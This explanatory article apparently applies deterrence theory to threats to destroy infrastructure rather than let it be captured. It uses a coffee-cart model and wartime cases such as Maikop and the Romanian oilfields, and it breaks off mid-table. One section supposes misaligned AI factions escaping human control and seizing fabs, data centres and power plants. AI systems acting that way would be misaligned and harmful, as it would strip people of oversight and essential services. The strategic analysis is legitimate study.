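# Threats to destroy infrastructure rather than let it be captured

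## What it means to destroy an asset rather than lose it

Asset denial is the removal, disabling or destruction of something valuable, such as a bridge, oil field, harbour or factory, so that an enemy who captures it cannot use it. The best-known form is scorched earth, in which a retreating army burns the crops and stores it cannot take along so that the invaders cannot live off the land. A destruction threat is a statement by an asset's holder that it will destroy the asset if the other side tries to seize it or refuses terms. Such threats now bear on whether Taiwan could keep China from invading by preparing to disable its own chip factories, and on whether people could win terms from hostile AI systems that need factories and power stations still in human hands.

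The holder is whoever controls the asset and could destroy it, which in both of these questions is a state or a lawful owner. The captor is whoever has seized the asset or wants to. In an invented example, Mara, the holder, sells coffee from a cart on the quay of a harbour town. Tom, the captor, wants the cart and is strong enough to take it.

If Mara hears that Tom is coming tonight to take her coffee cart, she can wheel it to her sister's garage. If she has time and the cart will move, she keeps everything and Tom gets nothing. The Soviet Union did this on the scale of an economy in 1941, when it shipped factories east ahead of the German army. Mara can also disable the cart by leaving it in place and taking home a part that the coffee machine needs to run. Tom can't use the cart for now, and Mara can restore it if she gets it back. Or she can destroy the cart by pushing it off the quay,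 so that nobody can sell coffee from it again.

The difference between disabling an asset and destroying it depends on what the captor can repair. If Tom can order the missing part and have it by Monday, Mara has delayed him by a weekend. If nobody makes the part any more, the cart is as useless to him as if she had sunk it, though she can still undo the damage. An enemy will more readily believe a threat to disable an asset if the holder can reverse the damage, because the holder loses less by carrying it out. But if the enemy can reverse it too, he has less to fear.

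### Acting in retreat and threatening in advance

Suppose Mara gives no warning and pushes her coffee cart into the water when she sees Tom coming to take it. She loses the cart, but she achieves her aim of stopping Tom from selling coffee from it. Likewise, a retreating army that destroys its assets succeeds to the extent that the enemy can't use them afterwards.

Now suppose that she warned him a week earlier. If Tom comes anyway and the cart goes into the harbour as she promised, her threat has failed, because she made it to change his decision. The American economist Thomas Schelling made this distinction for military force in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He argued that brute force succeeds when a government uses it, while the power to hurt is most successful "when held in reserve", and that successful threats "are those that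 do not have to be carried out".

A holder who plans to destroy an asset in retreat benefits from secrecy, because an enemy who knows of the plan will hurry to prevent it. A threat to destroy the asset, however, can only deter an enemy who knows about it. Because of this difference, a demolition during a retreat is good evidence of how much the enemy lost by it, but weak evidence of whether a warning would have kept him away.

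Still, the same act can serve both purposes, which gives threats of destruction an advantage over some other threats. Schelling pointed out that devastating the Soviet Union after a surprise attack, as the United States threatened to do, would not stop the attack. Once deterrence had failed, carrying out the threat would bring the United States no military gain. If Mara's warning fails, however, sinking the cart still keeps it from Tom, and if that matters enough to her, she has a reason to go through with it.

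### Deterrence, compellence, credibility and assurance

Deterrence is a threat meant to stop the other side from doing something, such as "Touch my cart and it goes into the harbour." Compellence is a threat meant to make the other side do something, such as "Give me your pitch by the ferry steps by Friday, or I push the cart in." Schelling introduced the term in *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of the same book, and wrote that the two differ in timing and initiative. Someone who deters makes the threat and waits for the opponent to move, while someone who compels has to set a deadline and act when it passes. A compellent demand is also harder to define. Tom knows what it means to leave the cart alone, but "cooperate with me" could mean almost anything.

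Compellence is especially awkward when all the holder can do is destroy one thing. Schelling observed that compellent pressure often has to continue until the other side gives way, and that a person who threatens to throw a large bomb unless somebody moves is in a poor position, because nobody believes the threat until the bomb has been thrown, when it is too late to prevent the damage. He gave the example of a film in which a pirate puts a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is. The captive stays silent because the pirate can't learn anything from a dead man. Mara's threat to her cart has the same defect, since once the cart is under water she has nothing left to bargain with on Saturday. A holder with many separable assets could instead apply pressure gradually, as Mara could if she owned forty good cups that Tom wanted and broke one a day.

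A threat to destroy an asset also shifts from deterrence toward compellence once the captor has acted. Schelling noted that a threat to make an opponent stop something already under way has much of the character of compellence. Mara only needs Tom to stay at home before he acts, but once he is behind the counter, she needs him to leave.

A threat is credible if the other side believes it, because carrying it out would be in the holder's interest or beyond the holder's control. Mara earns her living from the cart, so Tom may think that at the edge of the quay she would rather let him have it and go to the police in the morning. Her threat can still work if Tom believes her, despite what she would lose. In Schelling's example, a pedestrian stops a truck by stepping in front of it, even though he would be hurt far more than the driver in a collision.

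Some holders would prefer a ruined asset to a captured one. Mara might, if she had money saved for a second cart and knew that Tom would use the first to force her off the quay. Others need a commitment device, a step taken in advance that makes it harder to back down. Schelling's standard example is an army that burns the bridge behind it, so that an advancing enemy can no longer count on the army to retreat and has the last chance to avoid a clash. He also discussed handing the decision to someone less hesitant, as when a government lets it appear that commanders in the field have authority to act. Mara could leave the cart with her brother, who loathes Tom and would be less reluctant to destroy it.

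A patient captor can get around a threat to destroy an asset by taking it gradually. Suppose Tom wants a cart that its owner has threatened to sink rather than give up. He borrows a stool, then a milk jug, then offers to "look after" the cart on Mondays. No single step is worth sinking the cart over. Schelling called such encroachment salami tactics, and a destruction threat is vulnerable to them because the only response it offers is to destroy the whole asset.

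Tom has to judge both whether Mara would try to destroy the cart and whether she could do it before he stopped her. He may put the chance that she would try at 0.5 and the chance that she would then succeed at 0.8. On those invented figures, the chance that an attempt to seize the cart ends with it in the harbour is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The chance that an attempted seizure ends with the asset destroyed is called the execution probability, p. In any model of the captor's choice, he has to weigh p against what the asset is worth to him. Tom can only act on his own estimate of p, so preparations that Mara hides may raise the true figure without deterring him.

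The last part of a threat, and one that is easy to forget, is assurance, the promise that the holder will spare the asset if the other side meets the terms. In Schelling's account, the object of a threat is to give somebody a choice, and "One more step and I shoot" leaves no choice unless the listener believes that stopping will save him. If Tom hears that Mara plans to sink the cart for the insurance anyway, he loses nothing by trying to grab it and has reason to do so quickly. Assurance is again easier with deterrence, because each day that Tom stays away and Mara doesn't sink the cart gives him more reason to believe her promise. With compellence, he must wonder whether she will demand his bicycle after he gives up his pitch.

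There is also a tradeoff between commitment and assurance. The brother makes the threat more believable but the promise less believable, because he might push the cart in when Tom has only come to buy a coffee.

### Denial or punishment

Writers on strategy usually sort deterrent threats into two kinds. Deterrence by denial persuades the attacker that the attack will fail, while deterrence by punishment persuades him that the harm he suffers in return will outweigh what he gains. *An introduction to deterrence by denial* (Rushby, 2025), a review for the Australian navy's Sea Power Centre, traces the distinction to a 1960 essay by the American scholar Glenn Snyder. Mara is practising denial if she hires two dockers to stand beside the cart, and punishment if she lets it be known that she will sink the boat of anyone who takes it.

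Pushing her own cart into the water is neither of these, or a little of both. Tom takes the quay unopposed and loses nothing he owned that morning, but what he has taken is no longer worth having.

Whether destroying an asset counts as denial depends on the definition. Snyder, as Rushby quotes him, wrote of the capability to "deny the other party any gains", which fits a sunken cart well. But he also specified that the defender does this with forces that can block the enemy from taking territory, and a sunken cart blocks nobody. *Legacies Worth Considering*, an article on denial strategies from the US Army War College's press, distinguishes punishment, which adds to the costs of defiance, from denial, which cancels its benefits. On that reading, ruining the prize is denial. It fits neither category in *Beyond deterrence* (Zilincik and Sweijs, 2023), where the defender either inflicts costs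 far above the value of the conquest or frustrates the attack. *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (The American Interest, 2015) requires strong forces in or near the threatened place, so that victory becomes impossible or difficult. Teaching notes from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) make the distinction less clear by including cost in denial, which means the attack will not succeed "at anything approaching an acceptable cost", while punishment comes after the fact. Wrecking an asset at the moment of capture is on the border between the two.

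A more useful test is whether the captor already benefits from the asset before he moves. If Tom has never bought a coffee from Mara, the sinking takes away only a gain he hoped for, and the threat resembles denial. If he drinks three of her coffees every morning, he also loses something he already enjoys, and the threat includes punishment. This explains an apparent disagreement over Taiwan. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) proposed a package of measures to deter a Chinese invasion. In 19FortyFive, McKinney and Harris described the core of the package as a Taiwanese threat of "scorched earth" against the island's own chip industry, yet the US Army War College's *Broken Nest* podcast presents the plan as deterrence by punishment. Both labels fit, because China already imports the chips it would lose.

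Labelling a destruction threat as denial matters in practice because it can suggest a reliability that the threat may not have. Rushby reports that two leading writers on deterrence, Michael Mazarr and Lawrence Freedman, consider denial more reliable than punishment, but their reasons do not apply to destruction threats. Mazarr's reason is that a capability to deny amounts to a capability to defend, and Freedman's is that denial gives the defender control of the situation if the threat has to be carried out. Mara's ability to sink her cart does not defend it, and she controls nothing after sinking it. If Tom's real aim is to be rid of a competitor, he gets what he wants if she carries out her threat. Rushby also cites an argument by Zilincik and Sweijs that a defender can display denial forces in exercises, whereas a willingness to punish is hard to show. A destruction threat is closer to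 punishment in this respect, because the holder can rehearse the preparations but cannot give a full demonstration without destroying the asset.

### The AI scenario

The AI case is hypothetical. It supposes that misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their makers did not intend, have become able to act on those goals against people's wishes. It also supposes that they have split into rival factions, each a group of systems acting together for its own goals, in conflict with people or with other factions. In this scenario, people have lost control of the systems but still hold much of the infrastructure the systems run on: fabs, which make computer chips; data centres, which house the computers that store data and run software, including AI systems; and the power plants that supply both.

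People would then be in Mara's position. As deterrence, they could warn a faction that if it tries to seize a fab, it will get only a ruin. As compellence, they could demand terms, such as a guarantee of their safety or a lasting share of the electricity, and threaten to destroy the installation if the faction refuses. Schelling remarked in 1966 that a threat of pure damage "will not work against an unmanned vehicle", since nobody is inside to mind the collision. Bargaining is possible in this scenario only because it assumes systems that understand a threat and change their behavior to avoid a loss.

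The story so far leaves out two features of the scenario. First, Mara can live without coffee, but people also need the power plants, for hospitals, water pumps and much else, so part of the damage would fall on those who made the threat. Second, the scenario involves more than one rival, and the story has only Tom. If Ines already had a cart at the other end of the quay, she would be glad to see Mara's go into the water, and she might start a rumour that Tom was on his way so that Mara would destroy it.

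## A model of when the threat has value

Mara might use her threat to get Tom to pay for the coffee cart. She tells him that he can have it in working order for a share of the takings, but that she will push it into the harbour if he tries to grab it. Whether he agrees depends on how much she asks for and what he could expect to gain by grabbing the cart instead. A small model with invented numbers makes the comparison exact.

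### The most a captor would give up

V is what the asset is worth to the captor intact, and W is what it is worth to him wrecked. He loses c in seizing it, and p is again the probability that the threat is carried out. T is what he would lose by accepting the holder's terms.

If Tom accepts the terms, he gets a working cart and gives up T, so he ends with V − T. If he seizes the cart, he gets it intact with probability 1 − p and wrecked with probability p, and he pays c either way. On average that leaves him with

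(1 − p)V + pW − c, which equals V − p(V − W) − c.

He accepts only if V − T is at least as large. Since V appears on both sides, it cancels, and the condition becomes

**T ≤ c + p(V − W).**

The right-hand side is the most the holder can ask for. Tom would pay up to c to avoid a fight even if Mara made no threat. The threat adds p(V − W), his expected loss from destruction.

At an installation with a staff and a chain of command, p is the product of three probabilities: w, that the holder gives the order; t, that the staff then carry it out before the site falls; and s, that the destruction then works. If V = 100, W = 20, c = 10 and each of the three probabilities is 0.8, then p = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. The whole sequence therefore works only about half the time, even though each step is fairly dependable. The ceiling is 10 + 0.512 × 80, or about 51.

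| Case | p | V − W | Ceiling on T |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 80 | 10 |
| w = t = s = 0.8 | 0.512 | 80 | about 51 |
| t halved to 0.4 | 0.256 | 80 | about 30 |
| W raised to 60 | 0.512 | 40 | about 30 |

Tom can therefore halve what the threat adds either by arriving too quickly for anyone to act or by finding a mechanic who is good at repairing water-damaged coffee machines.

Because the three chances multiply, the holder gains most by raising the lowest. Suppose a government has excellent equipment and loyal staff, so that t and s are both 0.9, but w is only 0.2 because few people believe it would give the order. The ceiling is about 23. Raising t to 1.0 lifts it to about 24, while raising w by the same 0.1 lifts it to about 29.

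The formula also covers plain deterrence, in which the holder offers no deal and only wants the captor to stay away. If Tom gets nothing from the cart unless he owns it, he gives up its whole value by staying away, so T = V = 100. Even certain destruction would raise the ceiling only to 90. Tom would still seize the cart, because the wreck is worth 20 and the fight costs only 10. A destruction threat can keep such a captor away only if the wreck is worth no more than the cost of seizing it. It's easier to deter a captor who already benefits from the asset. If Tom's morning coffees are worth 60 to him, he gives up only the other 40 by leaving the cart alone, which is below the ceiling of 51.

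### Whether the holder would carry it out

So far w has been just a number. To see where it comes from, suppose that Mara has no commitment device, and that Tom already has his hand on the cart. She will sink it only if

**harm avoided > loss from wrecking + reprisals.**

The harm avoided is the harm Tom would do to her with a working cart. Because she is about to lose the cart anyway, the loss from wrecking it is only what she could still have got from an intact cart in Tom's hands, such as the chance that the police return it. Reprisals are any extra punishment she would suffer for wrecking it.

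Suppose Tom would use the cart to drive her off the quay, a loss of 50 to her. If she pushes the cart into the water, she gives up the chance of getting it back, which is worth 20 to her, and his cousins do 15 worth of damage to her windows. She would lose 35 in total, which is less than 50, so she pushes the cart in.

Now suppose Mara runs the pump that supplies drinking water to the quay, including her own house. She would again lose 50 if Tom took control of it. But Tom would keep the water running, so she would lose 60 by wrecking the pump. His cousins' retaliation would take another 15, as before. Since 50 is less than 60 + 15 = 75, she leaves the pump alone.

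The pump may be worth as much to Tom as the cart was, and losing it may hurt him just as badly, but that doesn't affect what the holder does when he comes. V and W affect only the captor's decision, while the holder decides based on her own losses. A threat that would be terrible for the captor can still fail if the holder would lose more by destroying the pump than by letting him take it.

### Why a threat that fails the test is empty

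Tom can work this out before he moves by reasoning backward from the last decision, a method game theorists call backward induction. The last decision is Mara's, once he has reached the pump, and she would leave it intact. The fight would therefore be his only loss if he refused her terms. So he sets p at zero, and the ceiling drops to 10 whatever she has announced.

Some outcomes look stable but depend on a threat that would not be carried out. Suppose Tom pays Mara 40 because she has said she would certainly wreck the pump if he refused. Neither could do better by changing plans alone, since Tom would face a wrecked pump if he refused, and Mara never has to act while he pays. Game theorists call this pair of plans a Nash equilibrium. But Tom is paying to avoid something that would not happen. The German economist Reinhard Selten excluded these cases by requiring each player's plan to be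 the best one from every point the game could reach, including points the players expect to avoid. According to Kamiński (2017), Schelling's idea of an incredible threat was intuitive but hard to formalize, and Selten supplied a formal version in 1965. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* on his work calls such threats "often empty", because the player would have no interest in carrying them out.

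Selten's 1976 model of kidnapping, which *Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) sets out and extends, involves a threat much like the threat to destroy infrastructure. A kidnapper demands a ransom, the family makes an offer, and the kidnapper then releases or kills the hostage. Killing brings him no money and, if the police catch him, a worse punishment. By backward induction, he always releases the hostage, even if the family offers nothing. To give the threat some credibility, Selten had to add a chance that the kidnapper would kill against his own interest. That chance is highest if the family offers nothing and falls linearly to zero as the offer approaches the full demand.

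Selten's result also suggests that the ceiling of 51 is too high. Suppose a killing would be a loss of 100 to the family, the chance of a killing is 0.5 if they offer nothing, and the police play no part. If the family had to pay in full or not at all, they would pay up to 50. In Selten's model they pay the full demand only if it is about 33 or less, because a partial offer already lowers the risk. Mara's formula assumes that Tom must accept her terms in full or reject them. If he can lower the risk by offering half, she should expect to get less.

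Iqbal and colleagues relax Selten's assumption that the police are equally likely to catch the kidnapper whether he kills or releases the hostage. If they are more likely to catch him after a release, releasing the hostage may no longer be his best choice. Likewise, if a captor intends to punish the holder whether or not she destroys the asset, she has no reason to spare it.

### How Schelling thought an empty threat could be rescued

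Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, accepted that people make threats they would have no reason to carry out, either before or after the event. He argued that they may still have a reason to bind themselves in advance if they expect the threat to work. The holder therefore has to change her own incentives before the captor acts, and let the captor see that she has done so.

In the model, Mara can make her threat believable by arranging a penalty for backing down, which adds to the case for destroying the pump. Her pump failed the test by 25, so any penalty above 25 would be enough. She might stake her reputation on carrying out the threat, sign a contract, or leave the decision to her brother. She could also give up the choice, like the army that burns its bridge. Schelling compared giving up the choice with the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which asks who was last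 able to prevent an accident.

The threat's terms have to be precise for this to work. Once a threat has failed, both sides would welcome an excuse not to see it carried out, so any loophole the captor can see beforehand weakens it. Schelling therefore advised tying the threat to visible acts rather than intentions. For example, "if you set foot on the jetty" is better than "if you turn hostile". The captor's best countermeasure is to act before the holder makes the threat. He can also visibly commit himself to going ahead or make himself impossible to reach, but he has to do so before the holder has bound herself, because after that, disbelieving the threat won't protect him.

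The holder may also not need to commit to certain destruction. Suppose Mara wants terms that would cost Tom 30. Accepting them would leave him with 70. Seizing the infrastructure intact would leave him with 90, which is 20 more, and seizing it wrecked would leave him with 10, which is 60 less. Because he could lose three times what he could gain, a one-in-four chance of destruction makes him indifferent, and a higher chance makes him prefer the deal. The formula gives the same answer, since (30 − 10) / (100 − 20) = 0.25. Schelling derived the same condition, in different notation, for threats in general.

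He also showed why a holder might want p to be no higher than necessary. A threat may fail for reasons she can't control, such as the message never arriving or her misreading what the captor wants. Suppose the chance of that is 0.2, and her loss from wrecking the asset would be five times her gain from a successful threat. If that gain counts as 1, committing herself to certain destruction is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 on average, which is worse than making no threat. Committing herself to a one-in-four chance of destruction is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.25 × 5 = 0.55. Strictly, the chance should be slightly above one in four, but this hardly changes the comparison.

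Schelling also described threats "that leave something to chance", in which the person making the threat doesn't fully control whether it is carried out. His main example was a crisis that could slide into general war without anyone deciding on it. Similarly, if fighting around a power station might ruin it without anyone giving an order, the captor faces that risk even if he doubts the holder would destroy the station deliberately.

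### Hidden information, bluffing and war

If Tom and Mara both knew all these numbers, and each could trust the other to keep a bargain, they should settle somewhere below the ceiling and leave the cart dry. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states so often fail to reach such settlements. He gave the example of two players dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each player, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

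More generally, suppose one side would win a war with probability q, and that fighting would make that side lose a and the other side lose b, measured as shares of the prize. Both sides would then rather accept any division that gives the first side a share between q − a and q + b than fight. Fearon called this the bargaining range. A destruction threat creates a similar range, because a wrecked asset is a loss that both sides could avoid. The upper end of that range is the ceiling on T, and the lower end is the least that the holder would accept rather than let the captor try to take the asset.

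Fearon argued that rational leaders can fail to reach a deal within the range because each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has a reason to mislead the other about them. He gave equal weight to a second explanation, that a side may be unable to commit itself to keeping the deal. This problem matters for any deal with an AI faction. He found a third explanation, that the prize can't be divided, less convincing because states can usually add money or other issues to a deal.

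Hidden information could lead to the cart being wrecked. Tom thinks there is a 0.6 chance that Mara would really give the order and a 0.4 chance that she is bluffing. As before, t and s are 0.8. If he knew she meant it, p would be 0.64 and he would pay up to about 61. If he knew she was bluffing, he would pay 10. Since he doesn't know, he uses p = 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.384 and will pay up to about 41. Suppose she means it and asks for 50. He would pay that if he believed her, but a bluffer would have asked for 50 too, so he learns nothing from the demand. He refuses and tries to seize the cart, with a 64 per cent chance of a wreck that neither of them wanted. If she had been bluffing and had asked for 40, he would have paid.

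The holder can't solve this by saying she is serious. Fearon showed that if holders lose nothing by making an announcement, they will all make whichever one gets the best response, so the captor has no reason to change his behavior. He found this pattern in July 1914. The German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days before the Russian foreign minister warned that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders expected Russia to make such threats whether or not it would fight, so the warning did little to change their minds.

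Schelling noted that evidence strong enough to convince an enemy of a capability may also help him defeat it. If Mara shows Tom how she would get the cart to the edge of the quay, he may raise his estimate of w, but he also learns where to stand to stop her, which lowers t.

In Fearon's account, a signal is informative only if a less determined holder might not want to send it. Mobilizing troops can qualify because it creates a real risk of war, which a leader who doesn't want to fight has more reason to fear. But everyone faces that risk, so such signals can reduce misunderstanding and still make war more likely.

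*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of signal. A defender can "burn money" on something it pays for whatever happens, such as a military exercise, or "burn bridges" by arranging a penalty that it suffers only if it backs down. In the model, burning bridges serves the defender better if the penalty is large enough either to discourage bluffing or to make even a reluctant defender fight. A penalty that makes reluctant defenders fight also leads to more war, because some challengers can't be deterred. A small penalty is dangerous because bluffers will accept it too, so the challenger sometimes tests a defender it suspects of bluffing and finds that the threat was real. In Mara's case, a penalty of 10 for sparing the pump would not close her gap of 25. She would still be bluffing, and Tom would find it harder to recognize a neighbour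 who wasn't.

As an alternative, Sawada and colleagues propose that the defender fix a rule for how it will signal its resolve before it knows how much it will care about the dispute. The defender stays free to fight or back down. Because the rule gives each signal its meaning, the defender can send one without sacrificing much. They suggest that laws or automated systems could hold a government to such a rule, and they cite American military alert levels as a partial precedent. The result is theoretical, and it depends on the adversary believing that the defender will still follow the rule after learning how much is at stake. This raises much the same credibility problem one step earlier, about the rule itself.

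Hidden information makes a failed threat possible but not certain. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war began is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The cart model is similarly better at comparing risks than at predicting what Tom will do on a given night.

### Where the model could mislead

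The model covers a single encounter. A holder with twenty installations might wreck one that she would rather have kept, to protect the other nineteen. Selten examined this idea with a chain store that faces a possible competitor in each of twenty towns. *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains that the store gives way in the last town because it has no future competitors to impress. Everyone knows this, so the store gains nothing by fighting in the nineteenth town either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) called the disagreement between this conclusion and plausible behavior "disturbing" and thought that explaining how people behave would take a theory of limited rationality.

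Trockel (1986) cites 1982 work by David Kreps and Robert Wilson and by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showing that even a slight doubt about whether the store might prefer to fight can make fighting early worthwhile. Kamiński writes that experimental evidence has also weakened the case for backward induction in some games. A holder with several sites may therefore make a more believable threat than the test for one site implies, though she may have to destroy something to establish it.

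The formula also assumes that the captor is neutral towards risk and cares only about averages. In the main example, seizing the cart gives Tom either 90 or 10, with an average of about 49. A cautious Tom would settle for a guaranteed amount below 49. If he valued each outcome by its square root, a standard way to represent caution, the gamble would be worth about 39 to him, and he would give up 61 rather than 51 to avoid it. A Tom who enjoyed gambling would give up less than 51. Fearon thought few leaders enjoy such gambles, with Hitler a possible exception.

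Finally, the model treats V and W as known. The captor may not know how much of an installation he could repair until he has inspected the ruins, and before then he has reason to claim that he could repair it quickly. The holder has reason to exaggerate the damage. With the numbers used here, a holder who mistook a W of 60 for one of 20 would ask for 51 from a captor who would pay only 30.

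## How much destruction has taken from a captor

Armies have captured oilfields and factory towns that the other side had just stripped or burned. These cases give a rough measure of V − W, where V is what an asset is worth to the captor intact and W is what it is worth wrecked.

The holders in these cases were retreating and offered no terms, so the evidence concerns the damage and not the power of a threat.

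### Moving the factories

Much of the Soviet arms industry lay in the path of the German army that invaded on 22 June 1941. In *Barbarossa*, the economic historian Mark Harrison (1992) writes that the Soviet government had done nothing to prepare these plants for evacuation. Planners had talked of spreading factories into the interior, but expanding existing ones was always cheaper. Soviet doctrine also held that the army would meet any invader at the border and drive him back, and suggesting that he might get further had become treasonous.

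The Soviet government created a Council for Evacuation on 24 June, though Fassbender's *The Transfer of Soviet Factories During World War II* gives the date as 3 July. Officials had so little guidance that many searched Moscow's libraries for accounts of evacuations in the First World War. Harrison calls the evacuation "an act of inspired improvisation", in which a few leaders, including Lazar Kaganovich and Alexei Kosygin, made up for the lack of a plan.

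Defence plants and their workers had the highest priority for evacuation, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Wartime Evacuation of Soviet Civilians, 1941-1943*. Local officials organized many of the moves just ahead of the German troops, often without waiting for instructions from the Kremlin. Workers dismantled the machinery and loaded it to go east. According to the Stockholm School of Economics' *The southern Urals as a touchstone for Soviet wartime performance*, thousands of railway wagons and lorries carried equipment, raw materials and staff to the Urals and beyond.

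Seventeen Moments in Soviet History reports that 1,523 large enterprises were moved in 1941 and 1942. Other counts range from 1,350 large defence plants moved in the second half of 1941 to 2,593 industrial enterprises of all kinds.

Factories could not produce anything while they were being moved by train, so the Soviet Union lost weapons output at the worst point of the war. By Harrison's figures, it built more than 2,200 aircraft a month in the third quarter of 1941 and barely more than 1,000 in the fourth. At the earlier rate, it would have had about 3,600 more aircraft by the end of the year. Monthly supplies of its main medium and heavy tanks fell from 540 to 400.

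The evacuation accounts for only part of this. Factories that stayed open were also short of materials, because supplies of coal and electricity fell by a third between the first and second halves of 1941, and steel by as much as half. Harrison, in *Total output and the productivity of labour in Soviet industry, 1940-1945*, gives the German occupation as the main reason industrial output stayed below its pre-war level until 1944.

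When the plants arrived, the Urals and western Siberia lacked workers, housing, food, transport links, electricity and metal, and Soviet civilians bore most of the burden of supplying them. Even so, industrial production stopped falling in December 1941 and began to grow again in March 1942. By mid-1942 more than 1,200 of the evacuated enterprises were running, so those plants had lost less than a year's production.

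Germany captured the buildings, but the machines and the people who knew how to run them had been evacuated. W fell close to zero, and the holder kept most of the asset's value. Evacuation serves a holder better than any demolition, but it takes time, and a mine or a dam can't be moved.

### Wrecking what could not move

On 3 July 1941 Stalin told the country by radio that a retreating Red Army must not leave the enemy a single railway engine or any grain or fuel. People were to destroy valuable property they could not take away.

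The best-known demolition was of the Dnieper dam at Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine, whose power station was the largest in the Soviet Union. Red Army troops blew up the dam in August 1941 to slow the Germans at the river and deprive them of electricity. The regional grid lost 19 per cent of its capacity.

The flood also killed an unknown number of people downstream. Figures of 20,000 to 100,000 civilian dead are widely repeated, on poor evidence. The Ukrainian historian Volodymyr Linnikov considers them exaggerated and puts the toll at about 3,000, as the German press did at the time. German propagandists had no reason to play down a Soviet atrocity, which gives the lower figure some weight, though they can hardly have made a full count. Even by that figure, the Soviet Union killed thousands of its own people in the demolition.

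The Donbas, or Donets Basin, a coalfield in eastern Ukraine, was a still larger prize. Germany captured most of it in the autumn of 1941. The territory that Germany occupied or cut off in the first six months of the invasion had produced more than 60 per cent of Soviet coal before the war. The occupiers got only a small fraction of what Soviet miners had dug in the Donbas.

The historian Joel Hayward writes in *Too Little, Too Late* (2000) that scorched earth in Ukraine and the Donbas convinced the German high command that it would probably find damaged wells and refineries in the Caucasus too. So it enlarged a special repair unit to 10,794 men, with 1,142 vehicles and six aircraft, and ordered the unit to follow the combat troops into the oilfields. In the model's terms, Germany was committing resources in advance to raise W.

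### The Maikop oilfield

By 1942 Germany was desperate for oil. On 1 June Hitler told his officers that he would have to end the war if he did not get the oil of Maikop and Grozny, the two main fields in the northern Caucasus. According to Hayward, Hitler had long known that the Soviets would not let him capture the fields intact. His planners responded by stressing speed, so that German troops would arrive before the Soviets could do permanent damage. The prospect of demolition did not stop Hitler from attacking, but this is a weak test of a destruction threat because nobody had offered him terms for the oil.

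German tanks took the town of Maikop on 9 August 1942. Soviet rearguards had already put hundreds of wells out of action, wrecked the storage tanks and crippled the refineries by removing vital components. Twelve days later a German inspector reported that only two wells were fit for development. On 8 September Dr Schlicht, a specialist from the repair unit, reported that the unit had found 4,000 cubic metres of oil and would need at least another six months to restore regular production. In November Hermann Göring, who directed the German war economy, complained that he was fed up with waiting and asked whether engineers could clear the blocked wells with something like a gigantic corkscrew. According to Hayward, the German army never got more than "a few dribbles" from Maikop.

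Military Review's *The truth about the captured Maykop oil*, a popular article that draws on German army files, describes the damage as less complete. Some wells in the region still worked, including 6 of 34 in one field and 6 of 11 in another. Together, the wells that worked or needed little repair could have produced about 1,745 tonnes a month, just under 1 per cent of the region's output before the war.

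The article attributes Germany's failure more to the nearby front and Soviet partisans than to the demolitions. Soviet troops held some of the fields until October and shelled others. According to the article, the Germans began repairs only at the end of October and had to give up in early January, little more than two months later. Hayward dates the start of the repair unit's work to August, but difficult terrain was still keeping its drilling equipment out in September.

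Germany also had no good way to bring the oil home. It lacked tankers, and fighting closed the one oil port it had reached. A German report had warned in March 1941 that only 10,000 tonnes a month could travel overland from the Caucasus, even if the fields were intact. German bombing and then Soviet demolition wrecked the refinery at Krasnodar, which had handled about half of the region's oil before the war. Military Review concludes that the Germans would have had to cut production by half even if they had captured everything in working order.

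This changes the estimate of V − W. If the region's pre-war output counts as 100, a captor could have used about 50 from an intact field and about 1 from the wrecked one. The demolitions therefore deprived him of about 49, and attributing the whole fall from 100 to them would roughly double the estimate of their effect.

Still, the half that Germany could have used would have been valuable locally. Its armies in southern Russia were running short of fuel, and officials were already asking whether Maikop could supply them directly. On 26 August the commander in the Caucasus reported that without reinforcements, fuel and air support his forces would soon have to take up winter positions. A working field and refinery might have helped those forces, even without a route for exporting the oil.

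Counting oil also understates what Germany gained from the wreck. Hayward writes that the campaign aimed both to relieve Germany's shortage and to cripple the Soviet economy. Maikop's destruction did nothing to relieve the shortage, but it still served the second aim because the Soviets had lost the oil too. In October, when Hitler accepted that his troops would probably not reach the main fields that year, he ordered his air force to destroy them. By then, a threat to wreck those fields would have done little to deter him. When a captor gains from the holder's loss, W can be well above zero even if the asset never produces anything for him.

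### Romania, 1916 to 1918

A German army had captured a wrecked oil industry once before. Romania was a large producer, and Gliech (2015), in *Petroleum*, notes that Germany bought most of its oil before the First World War. In August 1916 Romania joined the war against Germany and its allies, and by the end of November it was losing. The British government sent Colonel John Norton-Griffiths to stop Germany from getting the oil. *The destruction of the Romanian oil wells in 1916* (2009) describes the Romanian government as reluctant to let him go ahead.

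Europe Centenary, a history site, dates the burning of the refineries at Moreni to 28 November. The main refinery at Câmpina caught fire on 5 December, almost as German troops entered the town, and the 13 refineries around Ploiești burned on 5 and 6 December. Norton-Griffiths reported that the fires destroyed about 800,000 tonnes of oil, including 398,500 tonnes at Ploiești, though he was reporting on his own success. GEO ExPro's *The winning of Romanian oil* reports more than 1,500 blocked wells and 70 destroyed refineries, and quotes the German general Erich Ludendorff, who wrote of "a very thorough destruction of the oilfields".

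The Germans had the oil flowing again by the spring of 1917. When Kaiser Wilhelm II toured the area that September, an occupation newspaper in Bucharest praised German "diligence and tenacity" and described the debris that engineers had pulled from the wells. Even this propaganda reported that repairs were only beginning in some places. Europe Centenary's *The evolution of the Romanian economy under the German military administration* puts the output of occupied Romania at 666,841 tonnes in 1917 and 817,921 tonnes in 1918. Gliech's figures, which cover the whole country, agree for 1917 but not for 1918.

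| Year | Gliech (million tonnes) | Europe Centenary (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1914 | 1.8 | – |
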